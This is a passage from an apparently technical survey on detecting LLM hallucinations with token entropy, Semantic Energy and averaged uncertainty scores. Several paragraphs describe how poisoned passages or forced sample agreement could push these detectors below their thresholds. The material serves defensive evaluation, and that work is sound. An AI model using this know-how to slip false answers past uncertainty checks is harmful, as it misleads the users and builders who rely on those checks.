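When all the answers to a question fall into one cluster, token probabilities can still differ from question to question, as Liu's token entropy results showed. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of signal in *From Tokens to Semantics*, using seven question sets and four models, including GPT-5.4. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of questions with hallucinated answers had only one cluster of answers. They clustered by embedding similarity, which may have raised these figures.

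Their TopK score combines the average entropy over the most likely tokens with the variation in confidence across samples. Among single-cluster questions, the median score was higher for hallucinations than for right answers on six of the seven sets. But depending on the set, 21% to 56% of hallucinations scored below the median right answer. An uninformative score would give 50%, so the signal ranged from fairly useful to useless.

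For GPT-5.4, TopK had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81 across the seven sets, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for standard semantic entropy. The sets had at most 200 questions each, and the confidence intervals of the leading methods overlapped. Pawar and colleagues also tried a gated detector, which uses semantic entropy when the samples form several clusters and a classifier on token features when they form one. An attacker who makes all the samples agree can therefore force the detector to use the token classifier.

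Semantic Energy uses the logits, including their overall level, which is lost when the model converts them into probabilities. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that this level contains information about how familiar the model is with a subject. For $n$ sampled answers, let $z_{i,t}$ be the logit of the token that the model chose at position $t$ of answer $i$, and let $T_i$ be the answer's length. The energy of cluster $C_k$ is

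$$E(C_k) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C_k} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

Lower energy means less uncertainty. If five answers have an average logit of 20 and all agree, the energy is −20. If only three agree, that cluster's energy is −12. The score depends on both the logits and the size of the cluster, so it can still vary when all the answers agree.

Ma and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The third column, derived from their precision-recall results, gives the share of single-cluster answers that were wrong.

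| Model | Question set | Wrong when all samples agreed | AUROC of energy when all samples agreed | AUROC on all questions, entropy to energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.67 | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.62 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| ERNIE-21B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.59 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| ERNIE-21B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.66 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the single-cluster questions, so energy adds a modest amount of information. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that standard training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. The connection between that level and familiarity therefore depends on side effects of how developers initialise and regularise the model, and it may not hold for another model.

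Poisoned context may make both kinds of signal unreliable. Ren and colleagues found that false passages raised token probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues found that misleading context lowered logit-based uncertainty in two of three models. Token entropy and Semantic Energy would probably fall too, though neither Pawar and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested their scores on poisoned passages. A signal that detects a model's ordinary self-consistent errors may therefore miss errors copied from the prompt.

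### Averaging several scores

Combining scores should help when they fail on different questions. Bakman and colleagues standardized the scores from all the uncertainty methods they had tested, using each score's mean and standard deviation on 100 calibration questions, and then took an unweighted average. This requires no labelled answers. The table compares the average's PRR with that of the best individual method and that of a linear model, which was trained on labelled versions of the same 100 questions after each score was converted to a probability.

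| Question set and model | Best single score | Average of scaled scores | Trained linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Averaging matched or beat the best method on trivia but was worse on mathematics, where weak scores presumably pulled the average down. The comparison is demanding because a builder doesn't know in advance which method will be best. Averaging the raw scores did worse in all four cases because scores with a large numerical range dominate the result.

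These were ordinary questions, and an attack can remove the benefit of averaging. Suppose $K$ scaled scores have an average correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

Averaging uncertainty scores protects against manipulation of a single estimator but can make an attack that shifts all of them more damaging. If 19 scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of 0.73. A poisoned passage that lowers every score by 1 also lowers the average by 1, which is 1.4 of the average's standard deviations. More wrong answers may therefore pass a threshold set on clean data than if a single score were used. If the attack lowers only one score by 1, the average falls by just 0.07 of its standard deviation.

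Using the highest of the scaled uncertainty scores would force an attacker to lower all of them. Bakman and colleagues also tested this rule, which matched averaging the scores on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, at 0.83, but reached only 0.54 on GSM8K with Llama. It would also make it easier to create false doubt, because raising any one score could trigger abstention. A better mixture would combine scores that depend on different inputs, such as semantic entropy computed with the full prompt and disagreement between passages read separately.

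### Choosing by level of access

A builder who can see only a model's text output can still control which passages go into each prompt. For a RAG system, the first addition to semantic entropy should be a set of answers, each generated from a separate passage, with refusals counted rather than dropped. Questions that need several facts require small groups of passages instead. CoordGuard and RAGSentinel also work with text output alone, because they use separate models to inspect the passages. CoordGuard's threshold version is the more practical starting point where clean accuracy matters, and its full check typically took about 33 milliseconds per question.

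Token probabilities can be used to score questions on which all the samples agree. The builder should check what the provider returns, since GPT-5.4 gave Pawar and colleagues only one candidate per token when they requested five. It helps to compute and store the token score both with and without the passages. If an answer is uncertain from memory but nearly certain with a passage, the low uncertainty comes from the passage, which may be false, so a second source should confirm the claim before the system relies on it.

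With full access to the model, a builder also has logits and attention weights, and can test Semantic Energy on self-consistent errors and D-SCAN on poisoned prompts. Min and colleagues showed that changes to the model itself can also mislead detectors that rely on internal signals, so these scores should supplement the passage comparison rather than replace it. The training data for an attention classifier should include clean prompts in which one true passage states the answer outright. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to flag any passage that answers the question.
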